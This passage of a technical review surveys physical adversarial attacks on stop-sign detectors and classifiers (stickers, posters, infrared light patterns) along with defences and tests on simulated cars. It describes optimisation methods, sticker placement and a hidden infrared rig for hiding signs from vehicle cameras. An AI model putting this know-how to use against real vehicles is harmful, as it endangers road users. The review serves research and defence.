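On a road, this failure would usually come too late for the car to stop in time. A sign 3 metres to the side of a camera with a 60-degree field of view begins to leave the picture when the car is about 5 metres away. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h on a dry road. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that detects the sign from 5 metres away can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 30 km/h or less, even if it brakes immediately. The success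 rate therefore somewhat understates how well the stickers work at distances where a faster car could still react.

A larger gap in the test is its starting distance of 30 feet, or about 9 metres. By the same calculation, a car can stop in that distance only from about 40 km/h or less. A faster car has to start braking farther away, and the videos don't show whether the attacks would have hidden the sign from there. Eykholt and colleagues report that distance, poor light and sharp angles could remove the pattern's detail and make the attack fail.

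### The missing baseline and the two thresholds

Eykholt and colleagues report no detection rate for a clean sign in either setting, so their rates are not corrected for frames in which the detector would have missed a clean sign too. For YOLO v2, the correction would probably be small, since the same detector found the clean sign in every frame up to 10 metres in Wang and colleagues' later video. The correction is less certain for the last frames of each recording, because a detector might miss any sign that is mostly out of view.

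The two detectors also had very different thresholds. YOLO v2 reported a stop sign if its score, the box confidence multiplied by the label's probability, was at least 10%. The 2017 note had used the default of 25%, so the 2018 test was harder for the attacker. Faster R-CNN ran at its default of 80%, so a stop sign detected with 79% confidence counted as hidden.

The high threshold probably explains why the poster did slightly better indoors on Faster R-CNN, which the attacker did not know, than on YOLO v2. Because of this threshold, the drop from one detector to the other doesn't measure how much success an attack loses in transfer. Each detector's threshold was the same for the poster and the stickers, so comparing them is fairer, but the size of the gap still depends on the threshold. Suppose Faster R-CNN gave the sign a confidence of 70% with the poster and 85% with the stickers. At a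 threshold of 80%, the poster would succeed and the stickers would fail. Both would fail at 50% and succeed at 90%.

The results therefore give good reason to think that stickers transfer less well than a poster, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much less.

### Altering everything except the letters

ShapeShifter, published a few months before the full RP2 detector paper, changes only the red part of the sign. Chen and colleagues had found that changes strong enough to survive printing made the sign hard for people to recognise. By keeping the letters white, they could alter the red area more strongly and still leave the word readable. Their mask is smaller than a poster's but much larger than two stickers.

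Faster R-CNN may propose many overlapping regions for one sign, and an attack has to change the label in all of them. ShapeShifter therefore minimises the loss averaged over the regions and, like EOT, over random backgrounds, sizes and rotations. The step in which the detector discards overlapping regions has no usable gradient, so in each round ShapeShifter runs the detector once, treats the surviving regions as fixed, and computes how to change their labels.

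The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 labelled types of object. Stop signs are the only road signs among them, so an attacker couldn't make the detector label one "Speed Limit 45". Chen and colleagues instead made one design to be labelled "person", another to be labelled "sports ball", and a third that only had to prevent the label "stop sign". They printed a strong and a weak version of each and photographed them indoors from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away.

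| Design | Strong version: target label | Strong version: sign missed or mislabelled | Weak version: sign missed or mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 87% | 93% | 13% |
| Sports ball | 40% | 93% | 53% |
| Untargeted | no target | 73% | 53% |

The two versions altered the same area, so the columns on the right show the effect of strength alone. For the person design, the weaker version's success rate was 80 percentage points lower. All three strong designs failed from 5 feet at the steepest angle, which Chen and colleagues attribute to not simulating slanted views in the optimisation.

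In the drive-by tests, a strong print stood beside a real stop sign in a parking lot, and a car drove towards both from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 miles an hour. Every frame was analysed, and any detection with at least 30% confidence counted. Across the three videos, Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in all 1,217 frames but detected the altered sign as a stop sign in only one.

The detector reported a person in 47% of the frames for the person design, and a sports ball in 36% for the sports ball design. In most of the other frames, it reported nothing where the altered sign stood. The attack therefore hid the sign much more reliably than it produced the chosen label. Chen and colleagues add that real driving systems probably don't use a general detector like this one, and have little need to recognise sports balls.

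The control sign makes this stronger evidence than the 2018 RP2 videos, because the detector evidently recognized a clean sign in the same light and at the same distance. But the control was a purchased sign, and Chen and colleagues report no drive with an unaltered print, so the test can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the paper. They also show four photographs of real stop signs that differ from the standard, including some with graffiti or stickers. The detector found all four, with confidence between 64% and 99%. Ordinary marks evidently don't always hide a sign, but four selected pictures aren't enough to estimate how often they do.

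The prints transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues ran the 15 indoor photographs of each strong design through seven other detectors and counted the attack as a failure if the detector found a stop sign with at least 30% confidence. Adding up their counts gives these totals:

| Design | Photographs in which other detectors missed the stop sign |
|---|---|
| Person | 45/105 (43%) |
| Sports ball | 30/105 (29%) |
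| Untargeted | 3/105 (3%) |

The totals don't show the large differences between detectors. The person design hid the sign from one detector in 14 of 15 photographs and from another in none. Altering a large area is evidently not enough to make a pattern transfer. The intact letters may have helped the other detectors detect the sign, and the 30% threshold was also much harder for the attacker than the 80% threshold Eykholt and colleagues used.

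### Stickers at up to 25 metres

Zhao and colleagues returned to stickers on a real sign and tried to make them work from farther away. Their hiding attack covered 20 to 25% of the sign, about the same share as the RP2 stickers. They printed the pieces on an office printer and attached them to a stop sign they had bought.

Earlier attacks optimised the pattern only to change the detector's final output. Zhao and colleagues made two main changes to this optimisation. One was to also make the features that the network's inner layers compute for the altered sign differ from those for a clean sign. They report that this change increased the working distance and angle by 7%.

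The other change was to add realistic context, which Lu and colleagues had expected to protect detectors. Zhao and colleagues observed that a detector recognises a stop sign more readily in an outdoor scene with a pole beneath it, so they collected pictures of roads and stop signs from a search engine and placed the altered sign where a real one would stand. The optimised pattern then had to work even when the surroundings suggested a stop sign.

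The researchers filmed the sign with two phones at four angles, in 5-metre stretches from 5 to 25 metres away, on a cloudy day and a sunny one. The success rate is the share of all frames in which YOLO v3 failed to detect the sign.

| Condition | Average success rate of the stickers |
|---|---|
| 10 to 15 metres, all angles | 70% |
| 20 to 25 metres, all angles | 89% |
| Straight on, 5 to 25 metres | 60% |
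| 60 degrees, 5 to 25 metres | 83% |

The success rate measured straight on is the most relevant to a driver. If a sign faces the road and stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, the viewing angle is about 7 degrees at 25 metres and 17 degrees at 10 metres. It passes 30 degrees only when the car is about 5 metres away. Averages that weight 45 and 60 degrees the same as smaller angles therefore overstate how well the stickers would work on an ordinary approach.

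Success also rose with distance, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the detector working better at close range. Because the success formula counts every missed frame, part of the 89% may reflect how hard a distant sign is to detect, with or without stickers. They also filmed an unaltered sign and found that wide angles made little difference to its detection, so the higher rate at 60 degrees probably comes from the stickers.

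The 60% success rate straight on is close to the 63.5% that the RP2 stickers reached outdoors, but Zhao and colleagues measured it on a newer detector, over a stretch that began almost three times as far away. The altered area was about the same, so a better method probably accounts for part of the longer range. Zhao and colleagues also report that their attacks fooled detectors they had not been computed on in up to 72% of outdoor frames. That is the best result across their attacks, so it isn't directly comparable with the RP2 stickers' 18.9%.

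Their comparison of the three methods lists ShapeShifter's range as 40 feet. This figure matches its indoor photographs but leaves out the drive-by tests, which started at about 200 feet.

### Attacks beside the sign

A detector examines the whole scene, so an attacker can also place objects near the sign, which a mask limiting the perturbation to the sign's surface rules out. *NaturalAE* (2020) describes an attack by Huang and colleagues that used a board resembling an advertisement, placed a certain distance below a stop sign. Faster R-CNN then failed to detect the sign, even though its surface was unaltered.

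Eykholt and colleagues suggest a similar attack for long distances, where a camera captures only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering. They say an attacker could attach pieces to the sign's outside edge to change its apparent shape, but they did not test this.

For their appearing attack, Eykholt and colleagues stuck copies of a pattern on an office wall and a cupboard. From within 10 feet, YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25 to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers call these results preliminary. Zhao and colleagues made a separate poster, 60 centimetres square, which succeeded in more than 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day.

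Their poster contains one pattern inside another. The whole poster works from far away, and the centre works from close up. The poster did best at short distances and narrow angles, the reverse of their stickers for hiding real signs. A false sign has to be clear enough for the detector to recognise, whereas distance makes a real sign easier to hide.

### Infrared patterns on a newer detector

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) attacks signs with light that people can't see. The attacker shines an infrared flashlight at the sign through a transparent film printed with small squares. The squares block the light, and the rest of the sign looks brighter and redder to a camera without an infrared filter. The equipment costs less than 50 dollars and fits in a box that the attacker could hide in a bush.

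The attacker needs only the model's output scores. The search starts with squares in random positions, moves some of them, and keeps the new arrangement if it brings the scores closer to the goal. It moves fewer squares as it goes on. The researchers also use EOT, varying the distance, angle, brightness and alignment.

The design is object-constrained because a mask limits the squares to the sign, though light may spill past the sign's edge. If the lamp stands 2 metres from the sign and its beam spreads evenly, a wall 10 metres behind the sign receives about one thirty-sixth as much light, so the effect on the background should be small. As written, the formula for the simulated tests brightens every pixel that no square covers, including those outside the sign. If the program follows the formula exactly, the brighter background may account for some of the attack's success in simulation.

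Unlike the size of a sticker, the number of squares also doesn't measure how much of the sign is altered. A square keeps part of the sign looking normal while everything around it changes. The attack can affect the whole face, so it is closer to a poster than to stickers.

Zimmer and colleagues tested hiding attacks on YOLOv8 and on a Faster R-CNN that they had trained on German road signs. The simulated tests used stop signs together with eight speed limits, so these are not rates for stop signs alone. Success depended strongly on the surrounding light:

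| Simulated light on the sign | YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 lux | 100% | 100% |
| 3,000 lux | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| 4,000 lux | 95.4% | 91.9% |
| 5,000 lux | 84.5% | 56.3% |

In simulation, patterns computed on one of these detectors hid the sign from the other about 93% of the time. This is far above the transfer rates of the 2018 stickers, but the attacker could affect the whole sign, and the patterns did not have to be printed or photographed.

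For the physical tests, the researchers made ten patterns and projected them onto a sign under about 1,000 lux. With the camera 7 metres away, all ten hid the sign from the detector, both indoors and outdoors. The researchers then drove past the sign, starting 30 metres away, with a camera at the rear-view mirror. The detector missed the sign in 79.8% of frames at 10 km/h and in 85.7% at 30 km/h. In the static tests, infrared light without a pattern did not cause errors, so the arrangement of the squares evidently mattered.

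Light and the camera are the main limits on the attack. An overcast day gives roughly 1,000 lux and full daylight 10,000 or more, well above the level at which the simulated attack was already weakening. An infrared filter would also block the pattern, although Zimmer and colleagues argue that many car makers leave it out because it makes cameras worse in the dark. A printed poster or sticker needs neither low light nor a camera without the filter.

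The infrared tests did not include printed posters or stickers, so they don't show whether the gap between their success rates has changed on newer detectors. The 2018 rates don't apply to YOLOv8, or to driving systems built on models that process images and language together.

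## Simulated tests on many signs, with and without defences

The road tests used one print of each design, filmed on a few approaches. In a simulated test, researchers insert a computed pattern into existing photographs, so they can try it on thousands of signs and vary its size or position while holding everything else fixed. Simulated tests are less realistic because nobody prints or photographs the pattern. Most also use single pictures, so they can't show whether a sign stays hidden from one video frame to the next.

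### How REAP puts a patch on a real street scene

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built *REAP* (2022), a benchmark of 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. For each sign, a program fits a polygon or an ellipse to the outline and finds four reference points (three on a triangle), which it uses to calculate how to tilt and scale a flat patch to match the sign. The researchers checked all the results by eye.

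The program then matches the lighting. If P is the patch, with 0 for black and 1 for white, it replaces P with αP + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. It estimates both by comparing the real sign's pixel values with those of a clean digital sign. The final picture is

X′ = T(M)·T(αP + β) + (1 − T(M))·X

where X is the photograph, M the mask and T the tilting and scaling. The mask confines the patch to the sign, as in RP2.

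If a sign in shade has α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, a black sticker appears at brightness 0.2 and a white one at 0.6, so the difference between them shrinks from 255 brightness steps to 102. Stickers depend on strong changes to a small area, so this loss of contrast should make them less effective. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting step, attack success rose by 14 percentage points on one detector and 23 on another, while simplifying the tilt had a much smaller effect.

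To check the rendering, the researchers photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch and compared the real patches with simulated ones. The typical error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 brightness steps. That error could hide a faint poster pattern, but it matters less for black and white stickers.

### How often the patches worked

The team attacked the detectors Faster R-CNN, YOLOF, which works in a single pass, and DINO, which uses the newer transformer design. The attacker knew the detector but had to make one patch for each type of sign, using only five pictures that were not in the test. The table gives the share of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled, averaged over 100 sign types.

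| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks are less effective than researchers had believed. This holds for the two smaller patch sizes, which failed on most signs even when the count of successes includes signs that the detectors miss without a patch. With the largest size, the detectors missed at least half of the signs.

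They contrast these results with a success rate above 90%, cited from another study, for faint perturbations limited only by a norm. Because the figures come from different studies, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of confining the change to part of a sign. They make a better comparison between their own simpler simulation, which pasted one clean digital sign onto random backgrounds without matching the light, and REAP-S, a version of the benchmark that sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size and gives the attacker 50 pictures per group. With Faster R-CNN, the 10-inch patch succeeded on 97.5% of the digital stop signs but only 27.7% of the real ones in REAP-S. With YOLOF, the rates were 86.5% and 18.6%.

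The RP2 stickers covered 20 to 25% of the sign, according to Zhao and colleagues, or 150 to 190 square inches on a 30-inch stop sign. This is closer to the middle patch size in Hingun and colleagues' tests, 200 square inches, than to the largest, 400. Yet Hingun and colleagues say earlier physical tests reported higher success rates than their small patch achieved because those tests used patches close to the largest size. On REAP-S, the middle size succeeded on 56% of signs with Faster R-CNN and 53% with YOLOF, not far below the 63.5% that the RP2 stickers reached outdoors on YOLO v2. The detectors and signs differed, but for stickers of similar area, the simulated and road results are closer than Hingun and colleagues' conclusion implies.

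REAP-S contains 637 octagonal signs. A success rate measured on several hundred separate scenes has a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way, far less than a rate measured on 15 photographs. As with the printed signs, this margin doesn't include variation between patches.

### The same patch on signs of different sizes

The appendices of *REAP* give success rates by sign type, so readers can compare the same 10-inch patch on signs of different sizes. The shares below are based on the sizes the researchers assumed for each type.

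| Sign type | Share of the sign covered | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rectangle | 23% | 62.0% | 80.1% | 49.5% |
| Medium rectangle | 9% | 34.0% | 29.5% | 41.4% |
| Octagon (stop sign) | 9% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 2.0% |
| Large rectangle | 6% | 10.2% | 11.7% | 2.9% |

For rectangles, attack success rises with the share of the sign that the patch covers. Part of that rise may come from the way REAP-S counts errors, since labelling a small rectangle as a medium one also counts as a mistake. On Faster R-CNN, the patch succeeded on 89% of small diamonds and 6% of large ones, although the large sign has only 2.3 times the area. The detector may have mistaken many small diamonds for large ones.

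This problem doesn't affect stop signs because REAP-S has only one octagon group. To succeed, the patch has to hide the sign or make it look like a different shape. The patch covered the same share of stop signs as of medium rectangles but did worse on stop signs, possibly because of their unusual shape.

The researchers assumed that every octagonal sign was 36 inches wide. Many stop signs are smaller, and on a 30-inch sign a 10-inch patch covers 13% of the surface instead of 9%. The share of the sign covered is therefore a better guide than the patch's size in inches.

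### Ordinary stickers in chosen places

A sticker can also cause errors simply by covering a part of the sign that the model uses to classify it. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, using ordinary-looking stickers with no computed pattern. They trained 11 large image classifiers on German road signs and adjusted each sticker's brightness, contrast and blur to match the photograph.

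They placed the stickers at random, on the pixels where the gradient was largest, or by Monte Carlo placement, which was the most successful. Monte Carlo placement tried each sticker in 100 random positions, kept the sticker and position that raised the model's average loss most, and then repeated the process for the next sticker.

Up to five random stickers, covering as much as 20% of the sign, did not significantly reduce accuracy. Monte Carlo placement reduced it far more, so a sticker's position can matter more than its area. Of the five signs tested, the stop sign was the hardest to attack, which Bayzidi and colleagues attribute to its features being spread over the whole face. A 30 km/h sign differs from an 80 km/h sign by one digit, which a single sticker can cover, whereas a stop sign has a four-letter word and an outline unique in the dataset.

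They then put printed versions on real signs and filmed them from a car, starting 50 metres away. The universal patch in the table, designed by Brown and colleagues, is meant to work wherever the attacker puts it. The figures are the classifiers' accuracy, so a low number means a successful attack.

| Attack | Sign area covered | 30 km/h | Yield | Stop | No entry | Children crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
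| None | 0% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RP2 stickers | 20% | 29% | 67% | 100% | 72% | 1% |
| Universal patch | 24% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Ordinary stickers, Monte Carlo placement | 18% | 1% | 3% | 100% | 5% | 1% |

Ordinary stickers in well-chosen places did at least as well as RP2 on every sign while covering slightly less of it. Bayzidi and colleagues conclude that RP2 worked here because of its stickers' positions rather than their computed colours. Their results are evidence that placement matters, but they didn't compare RP2's colours with ordinary colours in the same positions.

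Covering the 3 on a speed limit sign also stops people from reading the limit, so these attacks don't always meet Gilmer and colleagues' condition that the sign should keep its meaning for human drivers.

No attack caused an error on the stop sign, whereas the RP2 stickers fooled the small GTSRB-CNN in most photographs and video frames. Bayzidi and colleagues used much deeper networks with inputs of 299 by 299 pixels instead of 32 by 32, which may have made the networks harder to fool. But they tested the printed stop sign on only two hand-picked networks, so the result doesn't show that large classifiers are generally immune.

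Well-placed ordinary stickers also transferred between models. Placements computed on ResNet18 reduced average accuracy across all 11 networks and the five signs to 30%. The best RP2 attack reduced it to 53%, and the universal patch left it at 91%. Different networks evidently rely on some of the same parts of a sign, and an attacker may find those parts without knowing which network a car uses.

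### Success against covered area

Two studies, REAP-S and *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019), varied the patch area while keeping the model fixed. Wu et al. placed a square universal patch at random positions and angles in pictures from LISA, the U.S. sign dataset used in the RP2 tests. Their success rates below are the fall in accuracy divided by the accuracy without a patch.

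| Test | Area covered | Success on undefended models |
|---|---|---|
| REAP-S, three detectors | 9% of a stop sign | 28–39% |
| | 19% | 38–56% |
| | 37% | 82–86% |
| | The whole sign | over 99% |
| Wu and colleagues, one small classifier | 5% of the picture | 23% |
| | 10% | 40% |
| | 15% | 59% |
| | 20% | 66% |
| | 25% | 77% |

The REAP-S rates are averages over all 11 groups, but the area column compares the patch sizes on a stop sign only, not the average area covered. In both tests, success rises with area. On the detectors, success rose more from the middle to the largest patch than from the smallest to the middle. The difference was greatest for DINO, which rose 10 percentage points in the first step and 45 in the second. On the classifier, increases in area tended to add less as the patch grew.

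Neither test separates the effect of the patch's pattern from the effect of covering the sign, because a larger patch also hides more of the sign. This is clearest in the whole-sign result, where the attacker could replace the sign's entire face. An RP2 poster has to look like a stop sign to people, but this patch did not, so the attack is closer to hiding the sign completely. The result is an upper limit on the success rate of posters, not an estimate for faint ones.

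In the edge-ring test described earlier, wider rings also succeeded more often. Together, the tests support the linear calculation's prediction that attacks limited to a smaller area succeed less often when the strength limit stays the same. The random stickers show that this need not hold for unoptimised patterns, and Monte Carlo placement shows how much of the lost success an attacker can recover by choosing the position.

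### Defences against whole-image noise

The usual defence, adversarial training, generates attacks on the model during training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. Researchers had mostly used faint perturbations of the whole image, and Wu and colleagues asked whether the resulting models would also resist stickers.

They trained LISA-CNN on perturbations of up to 4, then 8, then 16 brightness steps per pixel. They also tried randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common label. They then ran RP2 digitally on 40 pictures of stop signs, using the original sticker mask and counting any wrong label as a success.

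| Model | Accuracy without stickers | Accuracy with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 25% |
| Trained on whole-image noise | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 100% | 62.5% |
| Trained on rectangles, quick search | 100% | 84% |
| Trained on rectangles, full search | 100% | 90.5% |

Training on whole-image noise helped much more against that noise than against stickers. For noise attacks of up to 8 steps per pixel, it raised accuracy on all signs from 25% to 87%. Against stickers, it raised accuracy on stop signs from 25% to only 42.5%. With 40 pictures, the 95% intervals for the two sticker results are 14–40% and 29–58%, so this improvement is uncertain and much less clear than the benefit of training on rectangles.

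The undefended results also allow a rare comparison of whole-image and sticker attacks on one model. Whole-image changes of up to 8 steps left 25% accuracy, the same as the stickers, and changes of up to 16 steps left 5%. On this small classifier, confining the attack to stickers reduced its success about as much as halving the whole-image limit from 16 steps to 8. The comparison is rough because the whole-image test used all types of sign and the sticker test used only stop signs. Wu and colleagues left out posters because they thought a poster covering a stop sign would look highly suspicious.

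The stickers' 75% success rate is lower than the 15 out of 15 in the physical tests, even though a digital attack should be easier. Wu and colleagues trained a more accurate version of LISA-CNN (98.7%, compared with 91%), and the physical stickers had been enlarged by hand. Either could explain the gap.

### Why small changes everywhere are poor practice for stickers

In the linear approximation, the effect of a whole-image attack equals its per-pixel limit times the sum of the gradients' sizes. Training against this attack reduces that sum but doesn't control how the gradients are distributed over the image.

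Two hypothetical models each receive a picture of 1,024 pixels, and each model's gradients add up to 1,024. Model A has a gradient of 1 at every pixel, while model B's gradient is all in one square of 49 pixels, at about 20.9 each. Changing every pixel in the picture by 16 steps has the same estimated effect on both models, 16 × 1,024 = 16,384. A sticker that covers the square and changes each of its pixels by 127 steps has an estimated effect of 127 × 49 = 6,223 on model A and 127 × 1,024 = 130,048 on model B. Training on whole-image noise would not favour either model, although model B is about 21 times more sensitive to the sticker.

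The other problem is the size of the changes. A model that learns to tolerate changes of 16 steps per pixel never trains on a white rectangle over a red background. Its response to such a large change can differ greatly from the linear estimate. A sticker can also completely cover part of a letter, which faint noise cannot do.

Raising the training limit doesn't solve this. When Wu and colleagues raised it to 32 steps, the model misread more than 90% of clean stop signs. If the limit lets the attacker change every pixel as much as a sticker would, the attacker can replace the whole picture, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

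### Training on rectangles

Wu and colleagues instead trained the model on rectangles that could contain any pattern but covered only about 5% of the picture. The program slides a plain grey rectangle across each training picture to find where it raises the loss most, then computes the most harmful pattern for a rectangle in that position. A quicker version uses the gradients to choose ten promising positions and tests only those.

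The defence worked without information about the shape or position of RP2's stickers. It also worked against universal patches larger than those in training, though less well as the patches grew. Patches covering 10% of the picture succeeded 7% of the time on a rectangle-trained model, compared with 40% on the undefended one. At 25% of the picture, the rates were 38% and 77%.

The training lowered accuracy on ordinary signs from 98.7% to 95.8% with the quick search and to 92.5% with the full one. The results also varied with details of the training. For rectangles of 10 by 5 pixels, increasing the number of attack steps in training from 30 to 50 reduced accuracy against stickers from 82.5% to 73.5%, although more steps should produce stronger practice attacks. Differences of a few points between versions therefore deserve little weight.

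*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) also found that, on German road signs, models trained on patches in optimised positions were more robust than models trained on random patches in random places. This fits Bayzidi and colleagues' finding that random stickers rarely cause errors, since a model learns little from training on attacks it already resists.

### Defended detectors

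Hingun and colleagues used adversarial training on the REAP detectors, with patches at random positions on the signs. These are the attack success rates on REAP-S after training:

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 5.1% | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 23.5% | 34.7% | 0.1% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 53.6% | 64.3% | 4.3% |
| The whole sign | 99.2% | 99.1% | 66.2% |

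The training removed most of the attack's success with the smallest patch. On stop signs alone, the attack's success rate fell from 27.7% to 2.0% on Faster R-CNN and from 18.6% to 1.7% on YOLOF. But two of the three defended detectors still failed more than half the time against the largest patch.

The defended DINO's results on the main REAP benchmark look too good, because it missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% of signs with the small patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to patches seen in training. It may have learned to treat a patch as a clue that a sign is present, which would help in this test but not against an attacker who uses a different kind of patch.

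To look for hidden weaknesses, Hingun and colleagues let the attacker compute a new patch for every picture, knowing exactly how it would appear, which no one could do on a road. Success with the small patch rose to 16.0% on Faster R-CNN, 28.2% on YOLOF and 2.7% on DINO. The defences still held in most cases, but the attacks in the main test were well short of the worst case. The researchers acknowledge that better attack methods could close some of that gap, and they call their conclusion about robustness tentative.

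### Redesigning the signs

Road authorities control what signs look like, so they could change the signs instead of the model. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) searched for symbols and colours that make signs harder to attack. They worked with seven round and triangular signs, such as "no trucks" and "slippery road", but not the stop sign.

They needed a strong attack to test the designs. RP2's published sticker positions worked poorly because those positions were chosen for stop signs. They therefore combined RP2 with Wu and colleagues' search. The combined attack places several square stickers where each raises the loss most, then optimises their colours without restricting them to black and white. They compared it with the universal patch and Wu and colleagues' single rectangle on a model already trained against rectangles. For the same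 total area, four stickers beat both attacks and every other number of stickers tried. Several small stickers can cover separate important regions without covering the less useful space between them.

The redesign starts by choosing the best of several symbols for each sign, such as different drawings of a bicycle. It then adjusts the symbol's colour step by step while training the model against attacks. The table shows accuracy under attack for models that all had adversarial training. The four stickers covered about 5% of the picture.

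| Model and attack | Original signs | Redesigned signs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, four stickers | 67.5% | 83.9% |
| MobileNet, four stickers | 45.3% | 69.9% |
| ResNet18, whole-image noise of up to 8 steps | 49.3% | 74.4% |
| MobileNet, whole-image noise of up to 8 steps | 28.1% | 60.6% |

Most of the improvement came from giving each symbol a distinct colour, which makes a small sticker less likely to remove everything that distinguishes one sign from another. Accuracy on unaltered signs also rose.

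Rectangle training also worked less well on the original signs than on Wu and colleagues' stop signs. Four well-placed stickers reduced the accuracy of a rectangle-trained ResNet18 from 95.8% to 67.5%, although they covered no more of the picture than the rectangles used in training. The signs and models differed, but Wu and colleagues' 90.5% may partly reflect an attack that did not optimise the stickers' positions.

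Shua and colleagues used separate models and sign designs for stickers and for whole-image noise, and knew of no defence that handled both. In their user study, 108 participants recognised 93% of the signs redesigned against stickers and 94% of the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. The participants had a key to the signs and no time pressure from driving. The attacks were digital, and the dataset had only seven classes, whereas the standard German dataset has 43. The researchers say the method is not ready for real roads.

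### Benchmarks and defences since 2024

Some recent work still relies on the small classifiers from 2017. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* assumes that ideas tested on LISA-CNN should apply equally to other models. Bayzidi and colleagues' stop-sign result is a reason to test that assumption. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* leaves out larger networks such as ResNet50 because they have far more parameters than the usual models.

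*Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) also uses LISA-CNN, but its defence runs the classifier on historical street images of a sign as well as a current image. An attacker who puts stickers on a sign today can't alter older photographs of it. Like a map, this defence gives little help with a new or temporary sign.

For detectors, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 patch defences and introduces a large dataset of adversarial patches. It leaves tests of physically feasible attacks, such as patterns printed on clothes or cars, to future work.

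*AdvScene* (2026) criticises benchmarks built from fixed photographs, including REAP, because they can't move the camera around one patch in one scene. REAP can show that a patch works on 28% of stop signs, but not whether it works on 28% of the frames in every approach or on every frame in 28% of approaches. Only the second would be much use for hiding a sign from a car that remembers signs it has already detected. Driving simulators such as CARLA can vary the camera's path, weather and traffic around the same sign, but they replace real street scenes with computer graphics.

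## Tests on driving systems and commercial cars

A car's camera records a stop sign in many frames as the car approaches a junction, so hiding the sign in some of them may not change what the car does. In a typical driving system, the detector passes its bounding boxes to a tracker, which links detections of the same object across frames. A planner then chooses where the car should stop, and a controller applies the brakes.

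### From a missed frame to a missed stop

In their 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues model a tracker that starts following an object once the detector has found it in H frames in a row and drops it after R missed frames in a row. One pair of settings they tested, H = 4 and R = 6, comes from the Baidu Apollo driving system. At 20 frames a second, a tracker with these settings starts following a sign after 0.2 seconds of detections and drops it after 0.3 seconds without any.

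Another pair has R = 40 frames, or two seconds. Suppose stickers hide the sign in 80% of frames, independently of one another. The detector would have a 26% chance of missing the sign in all of six given frames, but only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of missing it in all of 40. A larger R therefore makes it much harder to hide a sign that the car has already detected.

The attack also has to last until the car can no longer stop in time. A car travelling at speed v with a constant deceleration a needs a distance of v² ÷ 2a to stop. Wang and colleagues used 6 metres per second squared for maximum braking and 3.4 for gentler braking, which gives these distances:

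| Speed | Maximum braking | Gentler braking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

Hiding a stop sign helps the attacker only while the car is close enough for the detector to find a clean sign but still far enough away to stop. A car crosses this stretch quickly. At 25 mph, it takes 0.9 seconds, or 18 frames, to get from 20 metres to 10.

### Stop-sign attacks on a simulated car

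Wang and colleagues tested whether existing hiding attacks could make a car run a stop sign. They used RP2, FTE (a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues), and the stickers of Zhao and colleagues. They printed the attacks at full size and tested five combinations of attack and detector.

The team stood each sign at the roadside and filmed it over nine distance ranges, from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often the detector found the sign in each range. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign, and the simulator randomly deleted detections to match the rates measured on the real print. The car used a standard tracker, the planner from Apollo, and the speed control from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. It made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

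None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line. Yet the RP2 stickers had an average success rate of 71.2% at the detector, counting every frame without a detection as a success. Averaging the paper's clean-sign results in the same way shows how little of that rate came from the stickers:

| Attack and detector | Missed, altered sign | Missed, clean sign |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% |
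| Zhao and colleagues, YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

YOLO v2 detected no clean signs beyond 20 metres, so more than half of the approach counted as a successful attack regardless of what was on the sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the sign with stickers slightly more often than the clean one. The stickers reduced detection only within 10 metres, where a car travelling at 25 mph or more can no longer stop in time.

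The absence of violations is therefore less surprising than it would seem from the 71.2% figure. It also covers only some of the tested speeds, because Wang and colleagues' later comparison includes only those at which the car always stopped for a clean sign. The comparison has no results for YOLO v2 above 25 mph or for YOLO v3 at 35 mph, where the car apparently failed to stop for some clean signs too.

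### Optimising for the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues identify two flaws in how earlier attacks chose the views used in the optimisation. The first is that these attacks sampled the sign's size in the picture uniformly. If L is the sign's width, D its distance and f the camera's focal length, the sign appears

s = L·f ÷ D

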